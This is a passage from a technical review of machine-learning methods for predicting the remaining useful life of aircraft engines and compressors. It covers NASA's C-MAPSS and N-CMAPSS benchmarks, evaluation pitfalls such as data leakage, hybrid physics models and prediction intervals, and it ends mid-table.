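1. The first layer has 32 filters. Each filter has a weight for every sensor in three neighbouring cycles, which makes 42 weights. At each position it multiplies the readings by the weights, adds them up with a constant and replaces a negative result by zero. Sliding the 32 filters along the window gives a new grid of 32 by 30 numbers.
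2. The second layer applies 64 filters of the same width to this grid, and the third applies 64 more. The output is a grid of 64 by 30. Each of its numbers now depends on seven neighbouring cycles of the original readings.
3. The network lines up these 1,920 numbers, combines them into 128, and combines those into a single number, the predicted remaining life.

A filter can detect a rise in compressor temperature if, for example, its weights for that temperature are −1, 0 and +1 and its other weights are zero. If the normalised temperature in three neighbouring cycles is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the output is 0.5, which is the rise over those cycles. A falling temperature gives an output of zero. The computer sets the weights during training by comparing the prediction with the label and adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error.

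The network has about 266,000 weights, more than 90 percent of them in the step that reduces 1,920 numbers to 128. Because it has many more weights than there are windows, it can easily memorise its training data. To prevent this, the researchers randomly switched off 30 percent of the values in some layers during training, and ended training when the error on a separate group of engines stopped falling. A deeper version with four convolutional layers did worse.

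In the test, the convolutional network gets the last 30 cycles of each engine. Its RMSE was 16.97 cycles on FD001, the simplest subset, and 15.68 on FD003. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, did slightly better on FD001, with 16.63 from the same 420 numbers, but worse on FD003, with 17.98.

### What recurrent and attention networks change

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window one cycle at a time and carries a memory forward. Ayodeji, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of attention-based multihead deep learning models*, give the central equation:

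new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

The network computes the candidate from the current readings and the previous output. At each cycle it also computes the forget gate and the input gate, which are numbers between 0 and 1. With an old memory of 2.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.8, the new memory is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. A forget gate near 1 lets the network keep a slow trend through all 30 cycles.

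Galchar and colleagues trained an LSTM with only 32 such memory cells and fewer than 7,000 weights, yet it did better than the convolutional network, with an RMSE of 14.93 on FD001 and 14.20 on FD003. When they removed five cycles of history from each test window, the RMSE on FD003 rose by 48 percent. They take this as evidence that the LSTM uses long-range history, but they had trained it only on full windows, so part of the increase may come from the change in input length.

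An attention layer gives the network direct access to every cycle, so that information from the beginning does not have to survive 29 updates. The network computes a score for each cycle, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of its internal values for all the cycles:

weight of cycle i = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(score₃₀))

With just three cycles and scores of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Transformers consist mainly of such layers.

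The evidence on whether attention helps is mixed. Ayodeji and colleagues added it to several kinds of network for this benchmark and found no consistent improvement. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, removed the attention step from a network with three parallel branches, and its R² on FD001 fell from 0.861 to 0.766. The full network trained for up to 80 passes through the data and the reduced one for only 40, so the comparison may overstate the effect. A version that kept attention but lost the convolutional branch, also trained for 40 passes, had an R² of 0.860.

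A much simpler method can match these networks. Galchar and colleagues summarized each sensor's readings in the window with five numbers (the mean, standard deviation, last value, total change and slope). They gave these to XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its RMSE on FD003 was 13.36, lower than the LSTM's.

### Published errors since 2016

Published errors have fallen by more than half over ten years. The following table shows RMSE in cycles. The figures up to 2024 are secondhand. *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* quotes the results for a convolutional network by Sateesh Babu, Zhao and Li, a deeper one by Li, Ding and Sun, and an attention network by Zhang, Liu and Ye. Galchar and colleagues quote the results for an LSTM by Zheng and colleagues. The two results from 2026 come from *A Hybrid Deep Learning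 Framework for Data Quality Enhancement*, by Abderrezek, Ouafek and colleagues, and *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, by Hossain, Seyam and colleagues.

| Year | Method | FD001 | FD002 | FD003 | FD004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Convolutional network, Sateesh Babu and colleagues | 18.45 | 30.29 | 19.82 | 29.16 |
| 2017 | LSTM, Zheng and colleagues | 16.14 | – | 16.18 | – |
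| 2018 | Deeper convolutional network, Li and colleagues | 12.54 | 24.24 | 12.43 | 21.94 |
| 2024 | Convolutional network with attention, Zhang and colleagues | 11.48 | 18.52 | 11.34 | 17.80 |
| 2026 | Convolutions and attention combined, Abderrezek and colleagues | 7.63 | 12.39 | 10.73 | 12.67 |
| 2026 | LSTM, Galchar and colleagues | 14.93 | – | 14.20 | – |
| 2026 | Convolutional network on whole records, *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach* | 9.26 | 11.04 | 7.16 | 11.42 |
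| 2026 | Four networks combined by XGBoost, Hossain and colleagues | 9.99 | – | 8.61 | – |

The network in *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach* improved mostly because the researchers prepared the data differently. They trained it on complete records instead of windows, cut a random 10 to 75 cycles off the end of each record, and had it predict the remaining life at every cycle. An earlier network of the same general type, trained on ordinary windows, had an RMSE of 13.51 on FD001 and 22.43 on FD002. The researchers also designed their own version of the network, so the data preparation may not account for all of the improvement.

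On FD001 this network had a lower RMSE than the 2024 attention network but a worse NASA score, 377 against 194. The printed formula lacks the "− 1", which could account for 100 points of the gap. A few large errors, probably from late predictions, would explain the rest.

The table also mixes tests that were not the same. One can check this from R², because R² = 1 − RMSE² / variance of the true lives. Rearranging gives the standard deviation of the true lives that each paper must have used:

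standard deviation = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

On FD001, Galchar and colleagues report an RMSE of 14.93 and an R² of 0.865 for their LSTM, which implies that the true remaining lives have a standard deviation of about 41 cycles. Hossain and colleagues report 9.99 and 0.899, which implies about 31 cycles. Both papers describe a test on the same 100 engines, which cannot have two different standard deviations. Remaining lives that vary less are easier to predict. With the same R² and a standard deviation of 41 cycles, the RMSE of Hossain and colleagues would be about 13 instead of 10, and their advantage over the LSTM would shrink by more than half.

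### Gupta's audit of the preparation choices

In 2026 Gupta measured how much such choices matter by training small networks with every combination of four subsets, three architectures (fully connected, convolutional and LSTM), three label caps (100, 125 and 150 cycles) and two window lengths (30 and 50 cycles). Gupta trained each of the 72 combinations from ten random starting points with global normalisation and from five with per-condition normalisation, for a total of 1,080 runs.

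Gupta guarded against leakage at each step. Each run set aside 20 percent of the training engines, split by whole engine rather than by window, and used them only to decide how long to train. It then trained a new network for that long on all the training engines, with the normalisation recomputed from all of them. None of these steps used the test engines, and their labels stayed uncapped.

Per-condition normalisation lowered the RMSE by an average of 4.39 cycles on FD002 and 7.40 on FD004. On each subset, it lowered the RMSE in all 90 pairs of runs that differed only in their normalisation. The reduction ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 cycles on FD002 and from 3.6 to 13.4 on FD004, depending on the settings. FD001 and FD003 each have a single operating condition, so both kinds of normalisation are the same calculation there, and Gupta used the identical results to check the software.

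For comparison, the 2024 attention network improved on the next best earlier method in *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach* by about 0.5 cycles on FD002 and 2 cycles on FD004. A researcher who compares a new network using per-condition normalisation with an older one using global normalisation could therefore credit the network with a gain that came entirely from the normalisation.

Gupta also calculated how much of the variation in RMSE each choice explains. Suppose the average RMSE is 28 with a cap of 100, 26 with a cap of 125 and 24 with a cap of 150. These averages differ from their overall mean by +2, 0 and −2, and the mean of the squared differences is 2.7. If the RMSE over all combinations has a variance of 5, the cap explains 53 percent of it. The actual shares were as follows.

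| Subset | Architecture | Label cap | Normalisation | Best RMSE in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 75.0% | 6.9% | same calculation | 15.97 |
| FD002 | 11.3% | 55.9% | 27.3% | 22.73 |
| FD003 | 74.8% | 11.4% | same calculation | 16.76 |
| FD004 | 7.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 21.78 |

On the two subsets with six operating conditions, the label cap and the normalisation together explained more than 80 percent of the variation, and the choice of network explained about 10 percent. On the simpler subsets, the choice of network explained about three quarters. When Gupta repeated the calculation with equal numbers of starting points, the cap and the normalisation switched order on FD004 but remained the two largest factors.

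These percentages depend on the experimental setup. The three networks were all small, and a wider range of architectures could have given architecture a larger share. The cap's share is large partly because Gupta left the test labels uncapped, which penalises a low cap on engines with long remaining lives. The best results on FD002 and FD004 both used the highest cap, 150 cycles. The networks also did not receive the three operating settings as inputs. With those inputs, a network could learn some of the correction itself, so normalisation would probably matter less.

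In another 720 runs on FD002 and FD004, Gupta tested the effect of returning the set-aside engines to the training data before the final training. This lowered the RMSE by 0.2 to 1.1 cycles on average. The practice is legitimate because the test engines remain unseen, but it is another source of differences between papers that is unrelated to the network.

The improvement in the NASA score was much less evenly spread. On FD002, 5 percent of the paired predictions for individual engines accounted for 89.5 percent of the gain from per-condition normalisation.

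### Leakage through overlapping windows

Data leakage can distort results far more than any of these choices. Two neighbouring 30-cycle windows share 29 cycles, and their labels differ by at most one cycle. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 percent of the windows to the training set and the rest to the test set, about 96 percent of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The model can then do well by recognising the neighbour and repeating its label, without learning anything that would help on a new engine.

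Shamim and colleagues tested the effect by training the same network on different splits of vibration records from a NASA bearing rig. The network classified the bearing's stage of damage rather than predicting its remaining life, and the researchers defined the stages by position in the record.

The researchers got 99.9 percent accuracy when they split overlapping windows at random. They then cut the record into 44 separate blocks and assigned whole blocks to training or testing before making any windows. Accuracy fell to an average of 30 percent, which is no better than guessing among three classes, and ranged from 20 to 60 percent between training runs. The two results are not exactly comparable because the researchers reduced the number of classes from four to three during the study, but that change cannot explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

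The study did not measure how much leakage lowers the error of remaining life predictions. Leakage works the same way there, because neighbouring windows have almost the same remaining life, but its effect may differ in size. The bearing data also came from a single run to failure, so even the careful split tested the network on other parts of the same bearing's life, and a fair test would need a second bearing.

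NASA's official test engines avoid this leakage because none of them appears in the training set. Leakage arises when researchers build their own test set from the training records, or use such a split to choose between models. For their own results on FD001, Shamim and colleagues used blocks of 150 rows, so parts of the same engine's record can be in both the training and test sets. Hossain and colleagues tested on the official engines, but they split the data into five groups by window rather than by engine to train the step that combines their four networks. The networks could therefore appear more reliable during that training than they are on new engines, though the test answers are not exposed.

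### What a better score on this benchmark means

A new record on C-MAPSS shows that a network and its data preparation together predicted the remaining lives of 707 simulated test engines better than earlier methods. Readers can credit the gain to the network only if they know that the older methods used the same cap, normalisation and test labels. Gupta suggests that every paper state these, along with the window length, the sensors kept, the engines used to compute the normalisation, how the operating conditions were identified, whether the split was by engine or by window, and the direction of the error in the NASA score. Reporting these details requires no additional experiments.

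Improvements in RMSE of less than about one cycle mean little. In *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach*, the RMSE on FD001 had a standard deviation of 0.96 cycles across ten training runs. The test set also adds uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, an RMSE of 10 measured on 100 engines has a standard error of about 0.7, so a method that is slightly better on these engines might be worse on another hundred.

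The answers have also been public for many years, so researchers can check their models against them as often as they like. If they publish the version that did best, the result will look better than it would on new engines. NASA's 2008 competition prevented this by keeping its answers secret. Entrants could submit results for the ordinary test set once a day and for the final set only once. When Gupta looked in July 2026, NASA's website said that downloading and scoring were unavailable for the competition data.

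Even a real gain applies only to engines that wear according to NASA's formula, so an airline would still have to test the method on its own engines.

The benchmark is still worth keeping because it lets researchers compare their methods. Before 2008, they mostly worked on private data and could not do this. The common data did not solve the problem immediately. Of the forty publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed in 2014, only five used the complete training and test sets of FD001, and only one did so for the other three subsets. But most of the 2026 papers in the table above report results on the official test engines, so their disagreements are visible.

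Training on C-MAPSS also takes little enough compute that one researcher could run 1,080 trainings to find out which choices matter. There are not nearly as many complete records for bearings or real engines. Because the true remaining life is known for every simulated engine, researchers can also use the data to test whether a method's prediction intervals achieve their stated coverage.

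## Adding an engine physics model to the neural network

The networks in the previous section had to learn from examples how altitude, speed and throttle change an engine's sensor readings, as well as how wear changes them. Engine manufacturers already know most of the effects of flight conditions, because they design engines with thermodynamic models like the one NASA used to simulate its 2008 engines. If such a model accounts for flight conditions, the network only has to relate wear to remaining life, which should take fewer run-to-failure records.

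Researchers combine physics and learning in several ways. Eker, Camci and Jennions (*A New Hybrid Prognostic Methodology*, 2019) used a physical model to forecast damage a short time ahead, then compared the forecast with past failure records to estimate the remaining life. Others add a penalty during training for predictions that break a physical rule. Bajarunas, Baptista and colleagues (*Generic Hybrid Models for Prognostics of Complex Systems*) see no compelling strategy for where to add the physics, because most designs suit only one kind of machine. For jet engines, Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (*Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics*, 2022) used an engine model to compute extra inputs for the neural network.

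### Engines that wear over recorded flights

Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues needed test data more realistic than NASA's 2008 engine simulations. For *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021), they fed flight recordings from a commercial jet into the same NASA engine model. The resulting data, called N-CMAPSS, cover 128 engines in eight sets.

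| | 2008 data | N-CMAPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | one snapshot per flight | climb, cruise and descent above 10,000 feet |
| Flight conditions | one or six fixed conditions | recorded flights of one to seven hours |
| Parts that can wear | fan, high-pressure compressor | fan, both compressors, both turbines |
| Start of the fault | unrelated to past flights | depends on past flights |
| Complete run-to-failure records | 709 | 128 |

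Each N-CMAPSS engine starts with a little random wear and then loses flow and efficiency at a constant rate. The simulation adds up the energy that each part has handled. When this total passes a limit that varies randomly between engines, a fault starts and the losses accelerate. Engines on longer routes reach the limit in fewer flights. In one set, the fault started at flight 19 on a long-route engine, flight 24 on a medium-route engine and flight 36 on a short-route engine. A method can therefore try to predict when a fault will start, which was impossible with the 2008 data.

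N-CMAPSS is still a simplified simulation. Its engines wear out in fewer than 100 flights, while real engines last for thousands. It includes only faults that change flow or efficiency, has no vibration or oil debris sensors, and represents maintenance between flights only as random variation in the wear.

### Tuning the engine model to the sensors

The engine model takes the flight condition and a set of health parameters, such as the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine, and computes what the sensors should read:

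(sensor readings, unmeasured quantities) = F(flight condition, health parameters)

No sensor measures the health parameters, so Arias Chao and colleagues look for the values that make the model's outputs match the sensor readings. They do this with an unscented Kalman filter, which keeps an average and a variance for the hidden state. The method repeats four steps every ten seconds of flight.

1. The filter assumes that the health parameters have hardly changed since the last reading. It runs the engine model on a few trial values around its current estimate. Three parameters need seven trials, far fewer than a particle filter normally uses.
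2. It compares the predicted sensor readings with the real ones and corrects the estimate. The correction is larger when the estimate is uncertain and smaller when the sensors are noisy.
3. The engine model runs again with the corrected parameters. It gives smoothed versions of the 16 sensor readings and 11 quantities that no sensor measures, such as the airflow through the turbines. These are known as virtual sensors.
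4. The network receives the 20 original signals (four flight conditions and 16 sensor readings), the 16 smoothed readings, the 11 virtual sensors and the three health parameters. From these 50 numbers it predicts the remaining life.

In an invented example, the filter corrects one parameter using one sensor. Each percent of lost turbine efficiency raises the exhaust temperature by 8 degrees. The current estimate is a loss of 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.5. The engine model therefore predicts a temperature 8 degrees above that of a healthy engine on the same flight, with a standard error of 4 degrees. The sensor reads 16 degrees above healthy, also with a standard error of 4 degrees. Because the prediction and the reading are equally uncertain, the filter moves its temperature estimate halfway to the reading, to 12 degrees above healthy, and the estimated loss becomes 1.5 percent.

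Climbing or throttling back changes the temperature far more than wear does, but the physics model already accounts for the effects of altitude and throttle. Normalising the readings separately for each operating condition also removed these effects from the 2008 data, which had only six conditions. This method can't easily be used when altitude and throttle change continuously.

To save computing time, the researchers ran the filter on a small neural network they had trained to imitate the engine model. Each prediction took about ten milliseconds.

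### Nine engines, with and without the physics

Arias Chao and colleagues trained on six engines and tested on three, all from an early version of one N-CMAPSS set. Two of the test engines flew shorter and lower routes than any training engine. They compared three types of network, each with the 20 original signals alone and with all 50 inputs. They tuned each network's size and settings for the 20 signals and did not retune them for the 50 inputs, which gave the data-only networks an advantage.

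| Network | RMSE, 20 signals (flights) | RMSE, 50 inputs (flights) | Change in RMSE | Change in NASA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.89 | 4.22 | −47% | −68% |
| LSTM | 5.02 | 4.40 | −12% | −20% |
| Convolutional | 4.95 | 4.14 | −16% | −21% |

The fully connected network improved most with the physics model. It uses one reading at a time, while the other two use the last 500 seconds of flight and can average out some of the noise on their own. Adding the physics model lowered the RMSE of these stronger networks by less than one flight.

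The improvement in warning time was larger. Arias Chao and colleagues measured how long before failure the convolutional network's error dropped below five flights and stayed there. This is stricter than the prognostic horizon defined earlier, because later errors count too. On the three test engines, the warning time rose from 11 to 31 flights, from 15 to 43 and from 24 to 37. They report an average gain of 127 percent.

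The researchers then trained both networks on only the three engines that had the same combination of faults as the test engines. The RMSE of the data-only convolutional network rose from 4.95 to 5.97 flights, while that of the hybrid rose from 4.14 to 4.22. This supports the claim that adding physics reduces the need for failure records, but the result comes from one choice of three training engines and the same three test engines. The researchers repeated the training five times, which shows how much the results vary with the random starting weights but not how much they vary between engines.

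Most of the benefit came from the health parameters. The smoothed readings lowered the convolutional network's RMSE from 4.95 to 4.90, the virtual sensors lowered it to 4.61, and the health parameters lowered it to 4.14.

The researchers also tried the method on FD002, one of the 2008 subsets. They noticed that 12 of its 24 columns are quantities that the simulator calculates and that real engines do not measure directly, so many earlier networks described as purely data-driven had some physics in their inputs. The convolutional network had an RMSE of 19.5 cycles without the 12 calculated columns, 17.6 with them, and 16.0 with the tuned health parameters, which was slightly better than the best published result at the time. Networks without an engine model have since reached 11 to 12 cycles on FD002, as the table in the previous section shows, although their data preparation differed.

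The hybrid is harder to compare with newer methods on N-CMAPSS. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) lists published errors but does not rank them, because the papers used different subsets, test splits, sensors and label caps. The paper's own model has 333 parameters, and its accuracy is within the range of the listed networks, two of which have more than a million parameters.

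### Compressors from airliners in service

Hakyemez and Gökhan cite an estimate that only about 24 percent of the data in recent studies come from real operation. For *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) obtained 18 complete service histories of air compressors on commercial aircraft. The data belong to Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier that funded the study and employs one of its authors.

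All 18 of these records ended in planned removals, so they are censored by the definitions used earlier, although Zhang and colleagues call them run-to-failure records. The model therefore learns to predict when the airline will remove a compressor.

The study relies less on physics than the engine work does and has no thermodynamic model. Zhang and colleagues scored every sensor channel on how steadily it changed with flight hours across the fleet. The surge margin, which measures how far the compressor is from a breakdown of its airflow, scored best. Blade erosion and fouling reduce it, but so does flying at high compressor speeds, so the team kept only the readings from climb and cruise and averaged them over time. Their two main features are the current surge margin and the surge margin lost since entry into service, each divided by the hours flown.

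A larger problem was that compressors of the same design have very different lifespans. One of the model's inputs is how far a compressor is through its life, so its predictions go wrong if the assumed life is 6,500 hours and the compressor lasts 11,000. Zhang and colleagues address this with domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained on one group of machines, the source domain, to work on another group for which no failure data are available. They adjust the time scale by estimating each compressor's life from its own early data. They fit a straight line to the first surge margin readings and extend it to the level at which airlines typically removed the training compressors. If the margin starts at 20 and falls by 1 every 1,000 hours, and past removals came at 60 percent of the starting value, the estimated life is 8,000 hours.

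The training data came from two compressors on one aircraft, which had lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 hours, and the test data came from three other compressors. The table gives the average size of the error in flight hours. The last column applies to the Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a variance with each prediction.

| Test compressor | Life (hours) | Boosted trees, fixed time scale | Boosted trees, adapted | Gaussian process, adapted | Constant-drift model | Coverage of 95% intervals |
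|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 | 2,413 | 93.2% |
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 | 1,477 | 97.1% |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 | 2,690 | 94.8% |

Adaptation helped on the two compressors that lasted much longer than the training ones, and was unnecessary on the one with a similar life. In the hardest case, the average error fell from 1,952 to 761 hours after two changes, adapting the time scale and switching to a Gaussian process. Adaptation alone, with the same boosted trees, reduced it to 1,149 hours. Boosted trees that used only the fixed time scale and no surge margin features had about the same average error, 1,150 hours, but fitted the overall trend less closely.

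The coverage figures are close to 95 percent, but each comes from many overlapping stages in the life of a single compressor. A model that misjudges a compressor's life will be wrong at many of these stages, so there are effectively three independent tests. Zhang and colleagues do not report the intervals' average width or how many misses were late predictions.

The errors in hours are also smaller than an operator would see. The model predicts the share of life remaining, and the researchers converted it into hours using the compressor's true total life, which an operator would not know. Suppose a compressor is halfway through a life of 10,000 hours and the model predicts that 60 percent remains. Using the true life, the prediction is 6,000 hours, which is 1,000 too many. An operator who knows only that the compressor has flown 5,000 hours would conclude that this is 40 percent of its life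 and that 7,500 hours remain, which is 2,500 too many.

In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues held out each of the 18 compressors in turn and trained on the other 17. The Gaussian process with adaptation had an average error of 412 hours, against 1,276 for boosted trees with a fixed time scale. The Gaussian process did worse than the fixed time scale on two compressors, where the early surge margin showed almost no steady decline and the line fitted to it was unreliable. The researchers note that such cases can be spotted early and suggest giving them wider intervals. They did not report coverage for this test, where it would have been most informative.

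### When the physical model is wrong

Adding a physics model would make predictions safer if it reduced late predictions and still worked on engines with unfamiliar faults. There is some evidence that it reduces late predictions. The NASA score fell by more than the RMSE for all three networks, which Arias Chao and colleagues take as a sign that the hybrid overestimates remaining life less. However, the score's penalty grows exponentially with the error, so the score would fall faster than the RMSE even if the share of late predictions stayed the same. Shrinking a late error from 7.89 to 4.22 flights cuts its penalty by 56 percent, so fewer late predictions can explain only part of the 68 percent reduction for the fully connected network.

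To test the effect of a badly tuned engine model, the researchers distorted the health parameters. The RMSE was 4.77 flights when they halved the estimated wear and 4.66 when they increased it by half, both better than the 4.95 of the network without physics. In the second case, though, the NASA score was slightly worse than without physics (0.59 against 0.56, in units of 100,000), so the safety advantage was gone. This difference in score is within the variation between training runs.

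This was a mild test, because the distortion multiplied every engine's wear by the same factor. A network trained on engines with the same distortion can learn to undo it. Arias Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is robust only when the missing physics affects the training and test engines alike.

A fault that the engine model leaves out is more dangerous. The thermodynamic model has no parameter for a failing bearing or degrading oil, so the health parameters could look normal until the part broke. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but say it applies to any method that does not model the physics of failure. A data-only network never trained on such a fault would probably miss it too. But the engine model can also mislead in a way that a data-only network can't. If a worn compressor changes the temperatures and the filter can adjust only the turbine parameters, it will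 attribute the wear to the turbine, and a mechanic may inspect the wrong part.

The test on nine engines could not reveal this problem. N-CMAPSS can degrade ten health parameters, but the filter tuned only the three that the simulator had degraded. In service, engineers do not know in advance which parts will wear.

The benchmark favours the hybrid in other ways too. The researchers trained their imitation of the engine model on output from the simulator that also generated the test data, so the physics was almost exactly right. When they gave the network the true health parameters instead of the tuned ones, the RMSE stayed at 4.14, which suggests that tuning errors had almost no effect on accuracy. The virtual sensors also include the surge margins of the fan and compressors, which N-CMAPSS uses to define engine failure.

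Arias Chao and colleagues reply that manufacturers check their performance models against many real engines before using them for prognostics. They add that the laws connecting the parts, such as conservation of mass and energy, are not in doubt, so the errors lie mostly within individual components, where the health parameters can absorb them. This makes it plausible that the method would work on a mature engine, but does not demonstrate it. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, list dependence on the model's accuracy as a main limitation of virtual sensors, along with poor transfer between operating regimes. A fairer trial would run the filter with a different simulator from the one that produced the engine data, or remove the failing part's parameter from the model and count the late predictions.

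The wider literature has the same gap. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies and found that adding physics consistently improved accuracy over conventional methods. They found too little evidence for some of the other claimed benefits, which include better generalisation and easier interpretation. Of the ten studies that combined separate physical and learned models to predict future damage or remaining life, five were about lithium-ion batteries. Another, by T. Li, combined Paris' law for crack growth with a regression on ultrasonic measurements of cracked aluminium joints and tested the method on five specimens. The combination predicted remaining life more accurately than either the regression alone or the crack model without the regression's corrections.

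## Tests of prediction intervals on turbofan data

Most of the neural networks described so far give one number for an engine's remaining life. Researchers can extend them to give prediction intervals, and can use the hundreds of known failure times in NASA's simulated engine data to check how often the intervals contain the true remaining life.

### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

A prediction can be uncertain because of noise in the data. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two engines have the same sensor readings at flight 150, but one fails at flight 190 and the other at flight 210. A network given only those readings must predict the same remaining life for both engines, so at least one prediction will be wrong.

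Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, arises because the network learned from a limited set of engines. If all of those engines had worn compressors, the network has little basis for predicting how long an engine with a worn fan will last.

More training data reduces only the model uncertainty, as Thil, Read and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator*. With records from 10,000 engines, a network could learn very precisely how much the lives of engines with the same readings vary, but the extra data would not reduce that variation. Reducing it requires better information about each engine, such as a sensor that can tell apart engines whose other readings match.

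### How a neural network produces an interval

The simplest method is a network with two outputs, a predicted life μ and a variance σ². During training, the penalty for each example is

penalty = ½ log σ² + (actual life − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the prediction is wrong by 10 cycles, the penalty is 3.61 for σ = 5, 2.80 for σ = 10 and 3.12 for σ = 20. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error on similar examples. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval is μ ± 1.96σ. The variance σ² covers only the noise in the data. It also tends to be too small, because the network's errors are smaller on its training engines than on new ones.

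Researchers measure model uncertainty by making several predictions for the same engine and seeing how much they differ. There are three common ways to do this.

- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. The computer draws a full set of weights, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times. Training usually has to find a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of values to learn, and it can only approximate the correct distributions.
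- Monte Carlo dropout uses one ordinary network. The random switching-off of values during training, known as dropout, stays on when the network makes predictions. Running the same window through the network 100 times gives 100 slightly different answers. Most prognostics studies that estimate a neural network's uncertainty use this method, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), because it is easy to add.
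- An ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

If each network also outputs a variance, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted lives

Suppose five networks predict 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55 cycles, each with a standard deviation of 8. The average variance is 64 and the variance of the five predictions is 11.6, so their sum, the total variance, is 75.6. This gives a standard deviation of 8.7 cycles and a 95 percent interval from 33 to 67 cycles.

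The interval widens if the networks disagree more on an unfamiliar engine. But networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake, and the interval then stays narrow.

### Conformal prediction

All these intervals depend on assumptions about the network or the shape of its errors. Conformal prediction avoids such assumptions by measuring errors on calibration engines, which the researchers kept out of training.

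Suppose there are n calibration engines, each with one prediction and a known failure date. The researchers compute the size of each error, |actual life − predicted life|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If a new engine comes from the same source as the calibration engines, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore at least k/(n + 1). For a 95 percent interval, k has to be large enough that

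k/(n + 1) ≥ 0.95, so k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up

The interval is the prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest error.

With 100 calibration engines, 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, which rounds up to k = 96. If the 96th smallest error is 22 cycles and the network predicts 60 cycles for a new engine, the interval runs from 38 to 82. With 19 engines, k = 19, so the interval's width depends on the largest error. With 18 engines, k would still be 19, but there are only 18 errors, so no finite interval can guarantee 95 percent coverage.

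The argument assumes that the engines are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new engine could just as well have been one of the calibration engines. It holds for any predictor, but a bad one gets wide intervals.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration engines. With any one set of 100, the true coverage will usually be between 90 and 98 percent.

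In this basic form, every engine gets an interval of the same width, whether it has 5 cycles left or 120. One remedy is to divide each error by its predicted size and rank the ratios instead. If the 96th smallest ratio is 2, an engine with an expected error of 3 cycles gets an interval of ±6, and one with an expected error of 12 gets ±24. Another remedy, conformalised quantile regression, trains a model to predict a lower and an upper limit directly, then uses the calibration engines to correct both. If the model gives 30 to 60 cycles and the correction is 4, the interval becomes 26 to 64.

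*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2022) first applied conformal prediction to remaining useful life. The study used a convolutional network and boosted trees on all four C-MAPSS subsets, with 15 random choices of calibration engines. Quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals on average. Coverage was best when calibration data from a similar point in an engine's life got more weight.

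The calibration set was 10 percent of the training data, which is only about ten engines on FD001. Ten engines are enough for a 90 percent interval, the highest level tested, but not for a 95 percent one. The ranked calibration errors came from all cycles of these engines, while the test used only the last recorded cycle of each test engine, so the two sets of errors are not strictly exchangeable.

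### Coverage and width on simulated engines

Della Libera (2019), in *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks*, trained three ordinary networks and their Bayesian counterparts on C-MAPSS, ten times each. The intervals in this early comparison left out the noise in the data. The Bayesian version of the deepest network had a lower RMSE than the ordinary one on all four subsets, but the difference on FD001 was negligible (14.48 against 14.51 cycles).

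Della Libera then trained the deepest Bayesian network on smaller shares of the FD001 data. The standard deviations here are the square roots of the variances in the paper.

| Share of training data | RMSE (cycles) | Standard deviation from model uncertainty (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.48 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 14.63 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 15.44 | 8.8 |
| 12.5% | 17.58 | 11.4 |

Model uncertainty shrank as the data grew, as theory predicts. But Della Libera set the noise in the data to zero and did not measure coverage. With all the data, a 95 percent interval from model uncertainty alone would extend about 6.6 cycles either side of the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve with an RMSE of 14.48, that interval would contain the true remaining life about 35 percent of the time.

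*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) covers both kinds of uncertainty. The study used 54 engines from five N-CMAPSS sets, 33 for development and 21 for testing, and built every method on the same convolutional network. The three Bayesian versions differ in how they draw weights during training. The calibration error is the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 0.05 means a gap of 5 percentage points.

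| Method | RMSE (flights) | Calibration error | Predicted standard deviation (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a variance output | 8.28 | 0.049 | 8.7 |
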